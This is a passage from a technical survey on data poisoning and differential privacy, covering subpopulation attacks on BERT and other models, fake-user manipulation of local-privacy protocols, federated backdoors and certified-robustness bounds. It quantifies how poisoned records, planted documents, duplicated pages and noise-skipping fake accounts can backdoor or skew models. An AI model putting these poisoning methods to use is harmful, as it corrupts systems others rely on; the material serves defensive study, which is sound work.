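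A linear model can't bend its decision boundary around a small group, so an attacker has to move the boundary for all nearby records. A larger model can learn to classify the group differently from the records around it. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments to test whether this makes larger models easier to attack. They used the Adult data, online comments labelled as toxic or not (CivilComments), and photographs of celebrities (CelebA), and they relabelled existing records instead of adding new ones. At their poisoning rate of 2, two thirds of the group's training records had the wrong label.

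At this rate, the largest models suffered on average 89 per cent more damage than the smallest on Adult, 45 per cent more on CivilComments and 22 per cent more on CelebA. At a rate of 1, where half the labels were wrong, the differences were 82, 27 and 0 per cent.

Model size mattered most for groups of medium size. One such group was 314 non-toxic comments mentioning Buddhists, out of about 269,000 training comments. The attack reduced accuracy on this group by 2 points for the smallest language model, BERT Tiny, and by 82 points for the larger BERT Medium. Two thirds of the group is about 209 comments, less than 0.1% of the training set. For the largest groups, model size hardly mattered, because the poison made up enough of the data to affect even the small models.

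The smallest groups were hard to attack with any model. Attacks on them did an average of only 4 points of damage on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA, apparently because the models didn't generalise from a few relabelled records to the rest of the group. Damage on these two datasets tended to grow with group size, whereas Rose and colleagues found no link between size and difficulty. However, Gupta and colleagues relabelled a fixed share of each group, so larger groups received more poison, while Rose and colleagues measured how much poison it took to reach a fixed level of damage.

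Private training may have a similar effect to using a smaller model, because clipping and noise also make small exceptions harder to learn. This is a conjecture, as neither study trained models privately. At ε = 0.1, the flipped-label argument rules out reliable learning only for groups of up to 21 records. The 314 comments are far above this limit, with mε = 31, so the guarantee does not prevent a private model from learning the group correctly from honest labels or incorrectly from false ones.

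## What counts as one record: examples, users and noise added by users

In most of the bounds so far, k has been the number of poisoned training examples. But differential privacy can protect any unit of data, and k is the number of units the attacker controls. Suppose an attacker uploads 1,000 poisoned examples from one account. If ε = 0.1 covers everything one user contributes, k is 1, and the attacker can multiply their chance of success by at most about 1.1. If it covers only a single example, k is 1,000, and the factor is e^100, which is too large to give any useful limit.

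User-level privacy at a given ε implies example-level privacy at the same ε, because changing one example changes only one user's data. Deriving a user-level guarantee from an example-level one requires group privacy, which usually gives a bound too weak to help. A developer with only an example-level guarantee can limit the damage by accepting at most ten examples per user. Each account then contributes at most k = 10 examples, so the group-privacy factor e^(kε) is at most 2.7 at ε = 0.1.

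The stronger guarantee requires the algorithm to hide a user's whole contribution. It must therefore clip the combined effect of the user's 1,000 examples, which also reduces the influence of honest users with a lot of data.

An attacker can also open more accounts. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) cites underground prices of 0.4 to 3 cents for a Hotmail account and 3 to 50 cents for a phone-verified Google account. At those prices, a thousand accounts cost between $4 and $500. The 2017 post about Netflix ratings expressed the hope that the cost of accounts would keep attacks small, but these prices would deter few attackers.

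### Split documents and duplicated text

Language models train on sequences of limited length, so developers cut long documents into pieces. If ε is defined per sequence and an attacker plants a document that fills 50 sequences, then k, the number of poisoned records, is 50. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^(kε) is e^5, or about 148. If ε is defined per document, k is 1.

The protection also depends on how the developer cuts the text into sequences. Suppose they join all the documents end to end and cut the result every 1,000 tokens. Inserting one short document then shifts every later cut, so nearly all the later sequences change. A sequence-level ε gives almost no protection in this case, even though the attacker wrote only a few lines. Cutting each document separately avoids the problem.

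Duplicated text also raises k. If an attacker posts the same page on 40 websites, each copy counts as a separate document, so k = 40 under a document-level guarantee. k is also 40 under a user-level guarantee if the developer treats each website as a separate user. The attacker may not have to make the copies, because other people may repost the page.

Removing duplicates before training can bring k back down to 1, unless the attacker rewords the copies. But the deduplication filter is part of the algorithm, so the guarantee has to cover it. If the filter discards every document that closely resembles another, an attacker could write one document that resembles 30 honest ones, which don't resemble each other, and the filter would discard all 31. Adding one planted document would then remove 30 honest records from the training set.

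### User-level privacy in federated learning

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to a sample of users, who may be individual phone owners or institutions such as hospitals. Each user trains the model on their own data and sends back an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server then adds the average update to the model.

To make this private for each user, the server clips each update to a length S and adds Gaussian noise to the sum, as DP-SGD does with the gradients of single records. It doesn't matter how many examples the user has or how they computed the update. If a malicious user invents an update or multiplies it by 100, the server still clips it to length S. The guarantee therefore also covers the edge-case backdoors of Wang and colleagues, provided few users take part in the attack.

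*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) also studies example-level privacy. For this, each user runs DP-SGD on their own data and adds the noise before sending the update. The ε of the whole system is the largest ε of any user. The paper assumes that an attacker can alter their own examples but has to run the training program as supplied. Xie and colleagues consider this realistic because phones often run a fixed program for federated learning, but an attacker who controls the phone may be able to replace the program.

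### An unchanged prediction and a limit on the attacker's cost

Xie and colleagues prove two guarantees, which hold at either level if k counts the corresponding units. One is that a prediction stays the same. They define the model's prediction as the class with the highest average confidence, where the average is over the randomness of training. Let F_A be the average confidence in the top class after clean training, and F_B that in the runner-up. Poisoning by k users can't change the prediction if k is less than

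K = (1/2ε) · ln[ (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ].

The 2 is there because an attacker can lower the confidence in the top class and raise it in the runner-up at the same time.

For example, one of Xie and colleagues' models has ε = 0.63 and δ = 0.0029. If it gives the top class 95 per cent and the runner-up 5 per cent, K is about 2.3, so the prediction withstands two malicious users. With these parameters, K can be at most about 4.5, or four users, even if the model is completely certain. This limit comes from δ, which is large because they set it according to the number of users, and there are only 200. Counting users instead of examples makes k smaller, but it also leaves fewer units, which makes δ larger when it is set this way.

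The other guarantee, Ma and colleagues' theorem with k users in place of k records, limits how far attackers can reduce their expected cost. Xie and colleagues measure this cost as the model's loss on images the attacker wants it to mislabel. At ε = 0.43, ignoring δ, two malicious users can't reduce that loss below 42 per cent of its clean value, and five can't reduce it below 11 per cent. In their experiments, attacks came close to the limit with few attackers but fell well short of it with more.

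Xie and colleagues tested handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, photographs of aeroplanes and birds from CIFAR-10, and tweets labelled as positive or negative. They divided the images among 200 users and counted each of 805 Twitter accounts as one user. The table shows their results for the aeroplanes and birds. The last three columns give the share of test images that the model classified correctly with a guarantee against the number of malicious users in the column heading.

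| User-level ε | Accuracy without attack | 2 users | 3 users | 5 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.1% | 17.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 87.4% | 28.2% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.5% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.9% | 0.4% |

With ten malicious users, the guarantee covered none of the images, but the models classified at least 82 per cent of the images correctly under the four attacks that Xie and colleagues tried. Without a defence, a backdoor attack by five users who multiplied their updates by 100 reduced accuracy from 88 to 55 per cent, close to guessing. The private model with ε = 0.53 stayed at 87 per cent, but so did a simpler defence without privacy, which takes the median of the updates instead of their mean.

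A smaller ε always improves the limit on the attacker's cost, but it improves the guarantee for predictions only up to a point, because the added noise also makes the model less confident. On MNIST, the model withstood the largest number of malicious users at an ε of about 0.63, where it was 97 per cent accurate. For the tweets, that ε was about 0.22. Accuracy there was roughly 55 per cent, compared with 64 per cent without privacy, so a guarantee that the model's predictions won't change is of little use. When users' data differed greatly, the models were less accurate and withstood fewer attackers.

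Xie and colleagues compared the two levels using MNIST models with ε of about 0.4. The user-level model withstood about five malicious users, though elsewhere the paper gives four as the maximum at any ε. The example-level model withstood about 12 poisoned images. The paper equates five users with 1,250 images, which seems too high. MNIST has only about 12,700 training images of zeros and ones, or about 63 for each of 200 users, so five users would hold about 320 images, still far more than 12.

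These guarantees apply to the average prediction over many training runs, which Xie and colleagues estimated by training up to 1,000 models. In one example, they trained 70 models at ε = 0.145 each and could guarantee some predictions against poisoning by about four users, with 80 per cent confidence. If someone saw all 70 models, the total ε would be about 10, which is weak privacy. The limit on poisoning is still calculated with ε = 0.145, because averaging the models doesn't increase the attacker's effect on the expected prediction of each one.

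### When users add the noise

In local differential privacy, stronger privacy can loosen the limit on what one attacker can do, instead of tightening it as in the cases so far. Users of such a system don't trust the company that collects their data, so each adds noise to their own report before sending it. Google has used this method to collect Chrome homepages, Microsoft to collect statistics on application use in Windows 10, and Apple to find popular emojis.

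The simplest example is randomised response. Suppose a company asks 10,000 people whether they use a certain app. Each person's phone reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite otherwise. At ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 52.5 and 47.5 per cent. A single report reveals very little, but the company can still estimate the number of people who use the app:

estimate = (number of yes reports − 0.475 × number of reports) / 0.05.

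The divisor is the difference between the two probabilities. Each yes report adds 10.5 to the estimate and each no report subtracts 9.5. An honest user of the app says yes slightly more often than no, so on average they add exactly 1, while an honest non-user adds 0.

Now suppose that the app's maker creates a fake user who skips the noise and always reports yes. This adds 10.5 to the estimate, as much as 10.5 honest users of the app. In general the number is

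e^ε / (e^ε − 1),

which is 2.5 at ε = 0.5, 1.6 at ε = 1 and 1.01 at ε = 5. Stronger privacy gives each fake user more influence, because the company has to magnify the reports more to recover the signal from the noise. If the attacker instead takes over an honest person's phone and turns a no into a yes, the estimate moves by 20 at ε = 0.1.

About 950 fake users, less than 9 per cent of the participants, could therefore make an app that nobody uses appear to have 10,000 users. A smaller attack would be hard to notice, because the noise added by honest users already gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 1,000, which is as far as 95 fake users would shift it.

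### Attacks that no local protocol can avoid

A cleverer way of adding noise can't remove this weakness. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that it affects every protocol in which each user sends one message without further interaction. If an attacker controls m of n users, the worst-case error in estimating the share of people who would say yes is at least a constant times

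1/(ε√n) + m/(εn).

The first term is the error without an attack. Users who lie about their data but add the noise correctly can move the share by only m/n, so skipping the noise lets them move it about 1/ε times as far.

In the attack behind the proof, m randomly chosen users all report yes. Someone who sees only the reports cannot reliably distinguish them from honest reports from a population with more yes answers. The proof covers other protocols because any private report on a yes-or-no question can be produced by running randomised response and then processing its output. An attacker can choose a fake yes or no and process it in the same way.

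The problem gets worse when there are more possible answers. Suppose a company wants to know how often people type each of d words. Cheu and colleagues show that, ignoring constants and logarithms, an attacker who controls m of the n users can distort the estimated frequencies by a total of m√d/(εn). With 10,000 words and ε = 1, this is 100 times the distortion those users could cause by lying about what they type, and an attacker with around 1 per cent of the users can make the estimates useless. In protocols where each user sends one noisy bit for every word, the distortion can reach md/(εn), another 100 times as much, although less vulnerable protocols are just as accurate when there is no attack.

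Cheu and colleagues' bound also applies to averaging gradients, the central step in training a model. An attacker who controls a share of users proportional to ε can ruin that average. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies federated training with local noise.

### Promoting chosen items

Attackers often want to promote a particular item, such as a phishing site on a list of popular homepages. Cao and colleagues studied this kind of attack on three protocols. In one, called OUE, a user sends a list of bits, one for each item. The bit for the user's own item is 1 with probability 1/2, and every other bit is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). A fake user can set the bits of all the target items to 1, then set enough randomly chosen other bits to 1 to make the total number of 1s look normal.

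Let β be the share of fake users, r the number of target items and f their true combined frequency. The attack raises the estimated combined frequency by

β(2r − f) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1).

Fake users who merely claim to have a target item, and add the noise correctly, raise it by β(1 − f) at any ε. With 5 per cent fake users and one target with a true frequency of 1 per cent, lying adds 5 percentage points. Skipping the noise adds 16 points at ε = 1 and 105 points at ε = 0.1. (The estimates can exceed 100 per cent because the protocol doesn't force them to add up to 1.)

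Cao and colleagues also attacked a protocol that identifies only the most common items. They used San Francisco fire department records, US census data and an artificial dataset with a million users. On all three, fake users making up 5 per cent of the total were enough to put ten randomly chosen items among the top 15. Fake users who lied but still added the noise couldn't promote any item, even at 10 per cent of the total. The value of ε made little difference to these results.

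They then tested two defences. With ten targets in the census data and ε = 1, the attack on OUE raised the targets' combined frequency by 158 points. Rescaling the estimates so that they added up to 1 reduced this to 46 points. Looking for groups of items that appeared together in suspiciously many reports caught almost all the fake users and removed nearly the whole gain, but only because every fake user promoted the same ten items. Fake users who each promoted a random selection of the ten escaped detection, although their attack was weaker. The attack on a protocol based on hashing still gained 43 points with both defences in place.

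A larger ε doesn't protect every kind of statistic. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Mean and Variance* (2022) describes attacks on estimated means and variances that work better at large ε, where earlier attacks are weaker. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) cites later defences including LDPGuard and LDPRecover. LDPRecover tries to recover the true frequencies from poisoned reports. Any such method that uses only the reports is subject to the limit proved by Cheu and colleagues, because a careful attacker can make poisoned reports look honest.

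### False data and skipped noise

This does not contradict the bound for one poisoned record, which compares two runs of the same algorithm on different data. In local differential privacy, the algorithm includes the noise added on each user's phone. With ε = 0.1, an honest person who does not use the app reports yes 47.5 per cent of the time. If they lie but the phone still adds the noise, this rises to 52.5 per cent, a factor of e^0.1, which is the most the definition allows. A fake user who skips the noise reports yes every time, a factor of 2.1. This factor is e^ε + 1, so it stays above 2 however small ε is. The bound does not apply here because the attacker has changed the algorithm, much like the attackers in NIST's taxonomy who tamper with source code.

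The guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to interfere with the noise. In federated learning with user-level privacy, a trusted server clips the updates and adds the noise, so anything a user sends counts as data. In Xie and colleagues' example-level version, users add the noise themselves, so the guarantee holds only if they run the program correctly.

One remedy is to check that users have added the noise, and Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa have proposed a verifiable form of randomisation that does this. In a survey at ε = 0.1, 1,000 fake users would raise the estimate by about 1,000 instead of 10,500 if they were all forced to add the noise. Cheu and colleagues suggest having each user's device certify its software, or using cryptography to get the benefits of a trusted collector without having one.

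They include shuffling among these cryptographic methods, in which an intermediary mixes up the reports so that nobody can link them to users. Cao and colleagues note that their attacks still work against shuffling, because users still add their own noise. But shuffling lets each user add less noise for the same overall privacy, which reduces what attackers gain by skipping the noise. If the ε on each phone can rise from 0.1 to 2, a fake yes counts for 1.16 honest users instead of 10.5. With secure multiparty computation, users can jointly compute a noisy total without revealing their answers, and some versions need no noise from individual users. In those versions, attackers can only lie about their data, and what they gain doesn't depend on ε. However, these methods generally need much more computation.

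## Certificates for single predictions

A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction for one input, such as the diagnosis of a particular patient, stays the same however an attacker changes up to R training records. The largest R for which the proof works is the prediction's certified radius. Ma and colleagues' theorems instead limit what an attacker can achieve on average, which can leave open whether any particular prediction changes. Xie and colleagues' guarantee for federated predictions is a certificate in which R counts malicious users instead of records.

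Because private training is random, the certificate concerns the class that it would choose most often. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, use this procedure:

1. Train many private models on the same data, each with fresh noise and fresh batches.
2. Run the test input through every model and count the votes for each class.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower confidence limit on the top class's true share of the vote and an upper limit on the runner-up's.
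4. Find the largest R at which group privacy guarantees that the top class would still win.

If the limits in step 3 overlap, the method gives no certificate for that input.

### From vote shares to a radius

Suppose training is purely private with ε = 0.1, and the true vote shares are p₁ = 0.9 for the top class and p₂ = 0.1 for the runner-up. Xie and colleagues' condition for a prediction to survive R changes, applied to vote shares with δ = 0, is

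e^(−Rε) · p₁ > e^(Rε) · p₂.

This holds up to R = 10, where the top class keeps at least 33 per cent and the runner-up gets at most 27 per cent.

Those two figures add up to only 60 per cent, although the shares of two classes must add up to 100. The test is too pessimistic because it lets the top class lose votes that the runner-up doesn't gain. With two classes, it is enough that the runner-up stays below one half:

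e^(Rε) · p₂ < 1/2.

The guarantee holds up to R = 16, where the runner-up has at most 49.5 per cent of the vote. A larger radius does not follow from ε and the vote shares alone, because a classifier that adds Laplace noise to a count and compares it with a threshold, like the spam-report example, can start with a 10 per cent error rate and pass 50 per cent at the seventeenth changed record.

At ε = 1, the two tests give values of 1.10 and 1.61. Both round down to R = 1 because an attacker can't change a fraction of a record.

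With more than two classes, the runner-up may hold only some of the remaining votes, which makes the radius larger. If the top class has 90 per cent and the runner-up 2 per cent, the simple test gives R = 19 at ε = 0.1. A test that also uses the 10 per cent total for all classes other than the top one gives R = 21.

The hospital can use the certificate even if its dataset is poisoned. If at most R records are poisoned, the clean data are at most R changes away, so the certificate guarantees that training on the clean data would most often give the same diagnosis, though that diagnosis can still be wrong.

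The certificate also covers only the vote, not the individual models. At R = 16, the attacker may have raised a single model's chance of giving the wrong diagnosis from 10 to 49.5 per cent, so a hospital that certifies the vote but deploys one of the models loses most of the protection.

### How many models it takes

The hospital has to estimate the true vote shares. If 900 of 1,000 models vote for the top class, its true share is above about 87 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius at ε = 0.1 falls from 16 to 13.

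Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the true share is 100 per cent. The table shows the largest radius that a two-class vote can prove at ε = 0.1 and 99.9 per cent confidence.

| Models, all voting the same way | Lower limit on the top share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 42 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 65 |

Each additional 23 records takes ten times as many models, because the radius depends on the logarithm of the runner-up's share.

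Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 models on MNIST and another 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). For CIFAR-10 they trained 500 models, each on 10,000 images. They also tried averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes. Counting votes gave larger radii for moderately clear inputs, because every vote counts equally, whatever the model's confidence. Averaging gave larger radii for the clearest inputs. Liu and colleagues expect the need to train so many models to restrict the method to systems that are particularly sensitive to attack.

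### Better accounts of Gaussian noise

For the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD, a single pair of ε and δ gives a smaller radius than necessary. If the noise just meets ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for one record, and the vote shares are again 0.9 and 0.1, a calculation using only this pair gives a radius of 16, the same as under pure differential privacy.

Liu and colleagues use Rényi differential privacy instead. It limits an average of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under the two datasets, raised to a power, so rare outcomes with extreme ratios matter less. For a power α above 1, it guarantees that

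Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S])^((α−1)/α).

There is no δ, and the developer can calculate ε for every α and use the α that gives the best bound. For the Gaussian noise in the example, this raises the radius from 16 to 29.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the privacy profile, the whole curve of ε and δ pairs. Let δ_R(ε) be this curve when R records change. The top class must win if

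max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ_R(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ_R(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest vote share that R changes can leave the top class. The second is the lowest combined share that they can leave all the classes except the runner-up. If the two add up to more than 1, the top class has more votes than the runner-up. The maximum includes negative values of ε, so the test also uses the limits based on failures. In the example, the test gives R = 39, more than twice the radius from a single pair with the same noise and votes.

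Because the method checks each mix of insertions and deletions separately, a radius of 100 requires 101 calculations. For DP-SGD, the certificate gives the largest radius that can be proved from only the vote shares and the training algorithm's noise and sampling. Proving a larger radius would require information about how the particular model learns.

### The error in Liu and colleagues' radii

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues claim guarantees "more than twice as large" as earlier ones. The table shows their published median and largest radius over all test inputs. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the records, without noise. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a method by Levine and Feizi, trains each model on a separate part of the data.

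| Data and model | Private, Rényi, votes | Private, Rényi, scores | Private, (ε, δ), votes | Bagging | DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 127 / 147 | 94 / 193 | 35 / 44 | 80 / 80 | 118 / 125 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 89 / 147 | 54 / 184 | 23 / 44 | 57 / 80 | – |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0 / 10 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 / 13 | 3 / 17 | 0 / 2 | 4 / 8 | 4 / 7 |

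The doubling applies only to the largest radii. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the median radius was smaller with differential privacy than with bagging or DPA.

Another common measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least R. On Fashion-MNIST, Liu and colleagues reported 52 per cent at R = 80, compared with at most 27 per cent for the other methods.

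The Rényi radii rely on a theorem with a mistake in it. If each of R planted records enters a batch with probability q, at least one of them enters with probability 1 − (1 − q)^R. The theorem replaces q with this larger probability in the privacy bound for one record and changes nothing else. Its proof assumes that the sum of clipped gradients never shifts by more than one clipping length, no matter how many records change. But a batch can contain several planted records, which together can shift the sum by several times that length.

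*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* identifies the mistake in an appendix and corrects it by dividing the noise σ by R. This makes the bound valid but very cautious. For example, suppose an attacker plants 50 records in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and batches hold 128 images on average. About 12 per cent of batches contain at least one planted record, and 94 per cent of those contain exactly one. The original theorem treats every such batch as containing one planted record, while the corrected version treats it as containing all 50. The full-curve method instead uses Schuchardt and colleagues' analysis, which weights each possible number of planted records by its probability.

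A rough estimate suggests that the mistake changed the MNIST results only moderately. The comparison there used σ = 3 and batches of 128 out of 60,000 images. With 127 planted records, a batch contains 0.27 of them on average, whereas the faulty theorem in effect uses a figure of 0.24. When the noise is this large and the sampling this sparse, the radius depends mostly on this average, so the true median radius may be 10 to 15 per cent lower than 127, at around 110. This is slightly below DPA's 118, but the full-curve method might raise it, so it is unclear which method is better on MNIST. The estimate doesn't apply to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the comparison used σ = 0.2 and the noise was smaller than one record's maximum contribution.

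### Certificates without noise

DPA splits the training data into N parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote. The training of each model must be deterministic. A changed record affects one part and so at most one vote. At worst, the vote moves from the top class to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. The prediction therefore stays the same if

2R < (votes for the top class) − (votes for the runner-up).

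With 100 parts and a vote of 90 to 10, the radius is 39. The largest possible radius is just under half the number of parts, which is 49 for 100 parts. The proof needs no confidence limits because the votes are counted exactly, not estimated from a sample. If the splitting rule can move a relabelled record to a different part, relabelling can affect two votes and so counts as two changes.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* shows that DPA fits the definition of differential privacy. An algorithm that picks one of the N parts at random and publishes it satisfies ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, because one changed record makes a difference only if its part is picked. This would be terrible for privacy, since it publishes 1 per cent of the records when N = 100. But for R changed records, δ is only R/N, which grows in proportion to R, whereas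 a bound calculated from a positive ε grows exponentially.

Splitting the training data leaves each model with few examples. With 100 parts, each CIFAR-10 model learns from 500 images, while each private model can learn from all 50,000. The comparison in the same paper therefore starts both methods from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The certificates cover only changes to the CIFAR-10 or MNIST records, so they don't protect against an attacker who poisoned ImageNet.

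At equal vote shares, DPA usually gives the larger radius. The private models in this comparison used σ = 3 and batches of 128, and most results are for eight passes over the data. According to the paper, sampled noise at these settings behaves much like ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q. On CIFAR-10, this makes eight passes equivalent to μ ≈ 0.048 for one record, or about ε = 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a radius of about 26, compared with 39 for DPA with 100 parts. If 1,000 private models vote unanimously, the radius is about 50, close to DPA's maximum of 49.

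Private training therefore needs more agreement among its models to match DPA. Its models could agree more because they are trained on all the data, but the noise reduces their agreement. More passes over the data may improve the models, but for given vote shares the radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passes. It would be about 27 per cent smaller at 15 passes than at eight.

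The two methods also count changes differently. In this comparison, the radii for private training are numbers of insertions and deletions, so relabelling a record counts as two changes, and a radius of 50 covers only 25 relabelled records. DPA's radius covers 49 relabelled records if the splitting rule keeps each one in its original part.

DPA takes much less computation to train. In the 2026 experiments, each DPA model made at most 400 passes over its part of the data, so training 100 of them took no more than 400 passes over the whole dataset. Training a thousand private models for eight passes each would take 8,000. Both methods have to run every model for each prediction.

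### Certificates against backdoors

The developer can extend the certificate to the trigger in a backdoor attack by adding Gaussian noise to the test input before each model votes and combining the resulting guarantee with the one for the training data.

For DPA, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gives a simple formula for the combination:

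δ_combined(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_input(ε).

With probability R/N, the vote comes from a model with altered training data, and there is no guarantee in that case. Otherwise the attack can affect the vote only through the trigger, and the noise on the input limits the trigger's effect. DP-SGD has no such simple formula in general, so the method combines the privacy curves numerically.

The next table shows the results of these calculations for vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, using the CIFAR-10 settings above. Trigger length is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, in standard deviations of the input noise.

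| Length of the trigger | DPA with 100 parts | DP-SGD, eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 39 | about 26 |
| 0.5 | 30 | about 24 |
| 1 | 13 | about 16 |

DPA's advantage disappears as the trigger gets longer. With Gaussian noise both in training and on the input, the squares of the poisoned records' effect and the trigger's effect add up, so a few poisoned records add little to the effect of the trigger.

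These triggers are very small. One of the MNIST experiments in the paper used input noise of 0.2 and a trigger of length 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1. The visible patch in BadNets changed several pixels and would be far too large for the certificate to cover. Larger input noise would cover longer triggers but make the images harder to classify.

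### Certificates from noisy data

Rose and Oprea extend this approach to other kinds of noise and other limits on the attacker. Their training procedure draws a random sample of the records, adds noise to the features, randomly changes some labels, and adds noise to the test input. The learning algorithm doesn't have to be private, because the randomness comes before it. Their attacker can alter existing records but can't insert or delete any.

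A developer can set separate limits on how many records an attacker can alter and on how far they can change each record's features, each record's label, and the test input. The certificate is based on an f-divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The developer calculates how large the divergence between clean and poisoned training can be under these limits, then searches for the worst vote shares consistent with it. This search involves only three numbers: the shares of the top class, the runner-up, and all other classes combined. If the top class is still ahead in the worst case, the prediction is certified.

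For differential privacy, the most useful members of this family are the hockey-stick divergences, which give the value of δ for every ε. Rényi divergences, which also fit the framework, are easier to add up over many sources of noise but can give smaller radii. The calculation at the start of this section is a special case of the framework that uses a worst-case ratio of e^(Rε) in place of a divergence.

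Suppose bagging trains each model on 500 records drawn at random, with replacement, from 50,000. An attack has no effect on a model whose sample contains none of the altered records. If the top two classes have vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction cannot change as long as fewer than 40 per cent of samples contain an altered record, which gives a radius of 51 altered records. With the same vote shares, DPA with 100 parts also trains each model on 500 records but gives a radius of 39.

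If the attacker can't change labels and can move each record's features by at most one standard deviation of the feature noise, a sample with one altered record has at most a 38 per cent chance of making a difference, instead of 100 per cent. The radius then rises to about 160. Assumptions about the attacker can therefore matter more than the choice between private training and DPA, but they have to be true. The limit on moving features doesn't apply to an attacker who can submit any record.

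Rose and Oprea used the framework to certify models trained by bagging with Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise against attackers with such limits. They say nobody had done this before.

### What these radii mean for groups

If 60 per cent of a group's test inputs have correct predictions with a radius of at least 30, no attack that changes 30 records can reduce accuracy on the group's test inputs below 60 per cent, unless the confidence limits are wrong. Certified accuracy can therefore give a guarantee against subpopulation attacks as well as attacks on one input. The guarantee is somewhat conservative for groups, because each certificate allows for the worst poison for its own input, while a real attacker has to choose one set of poison for the whole group.

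The radii are too small to cover some published attacks. Jagielski and colleagues inserted 126 images to attack a CIFAR-10 cluster, but a unanimous vote of 1,000 private models can cover only about 50 at the 2026 settings. Gupta and colleagues relabelled 209 of the comments that mention Buddhists, which counts as 418 insertions and deletions.

For some groups, no method could certify a large enough radius. Suppose a method can learn either answer from the labels of the hospital's m patients over eighty. Let R be the certified radius when all m labels are "helps", and R* the radius when all m are "doesn't help". If R + R* were at least m, some mixture of labels would lie within both radii, and the method would have to predict both answers for it. This is impossible, so R + R* must be less than m. With 500 patients, at least one radius is therefore 249 or smaller.

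A private method may come close to this limit even when the hospital can't prove it. The noisy vote with ε = 0.1 and 500 honest patients gives the right answer more than half the time after any 249 relabellings. But if the hospital can only run the vote 1,000 times and count the results, it can certify the prediction against only 42 relabellings. Certifying it against all 249 this way would take about 900 billion runs. For a simple vote, the hospital can calculate the probability directly, but nobody knows how to do that for a neural network trained with DP-SGD.

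DPA has the opposite problem with small groups. If a group has 20 records and there are 100 parts, at least 80 of the models are trained without any of its records. These models classify members of the group by their resemblance to other records, and if there is little resemblance, the vote is likely to be wrong even without an attack. Using fewer parts would let a larger share of the models learn about the group, but it would also lower the largest possible radius, which is nine with 20 parts.

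## What attacks on privately trained models have shown

A certificate proves that an attack needs more than a certain number of records, whereas an experiment tests only one attack, and if that fails, a better one might still work. But experiments can cover cases where every certificate is vacuous. In several such cases, private training has stopped far more poison than its guarantee covers, and researchers disagree about why.

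### Attacks on small private models

Ma and colleagues designed attacks specifically for private learners. Besides the attack on orthopaedic patient data, they ran one on 317 artificial points in a disc, labelled by which side of a diagonal line they lay on. The learner was logistic regression at ε = 0.1, made private by a random term in the loss. The attacker could move points but not relabel them.

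In the most effective version, the attacker first solved an easier problem in which they could move every point but each movement was penalised. They kept the k points that had moved furthest, then adjusted only those by gradient descent, using fresh samples of the learner's noise. The table shows results for three goals. The "wanted labels" divide a grid of test points by a vertical line instead of the diagonal.

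| Attacker's goal | Measure | 10 points moved | All 317 moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model get the grid wrong | Average loss (higher is better for the attacker) | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| Make the model give the wanted labels | Average loss (lower is better for the attacker) | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Make the model's parameters match a target | Half the squared distance (lower is better for the attacker) | 3.43 | 1.20 |

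Moving ten points made little difference, but the attacks improved as the number of moved points, k, rose from 20 to 100. They still stayed far from the theoretical limit. With all 317 points moved, kε is 31.7, and the bound allows a non-negative cost to fall to less than a ten-trillionth of its value on clean data.

Ma and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gap, weak attacks and a loose bound. The parameter-matching test supports the second, at least for large k. In one run, ordinary logistic regression on the poisoned data would have learned the parameters (2.21, 0.04), close to the target of (2.6, 0). If the private models were centred there, the remaining distance to the target would explain only 0.08 of the attacker's cost of 1.08. Nearly all of the rest would come from the learner's noise, which scatters the models around their centre. The attacker can reduce this scatter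 by arranging the data well, but probably can't eliminate it, and the bound doesn't include it.

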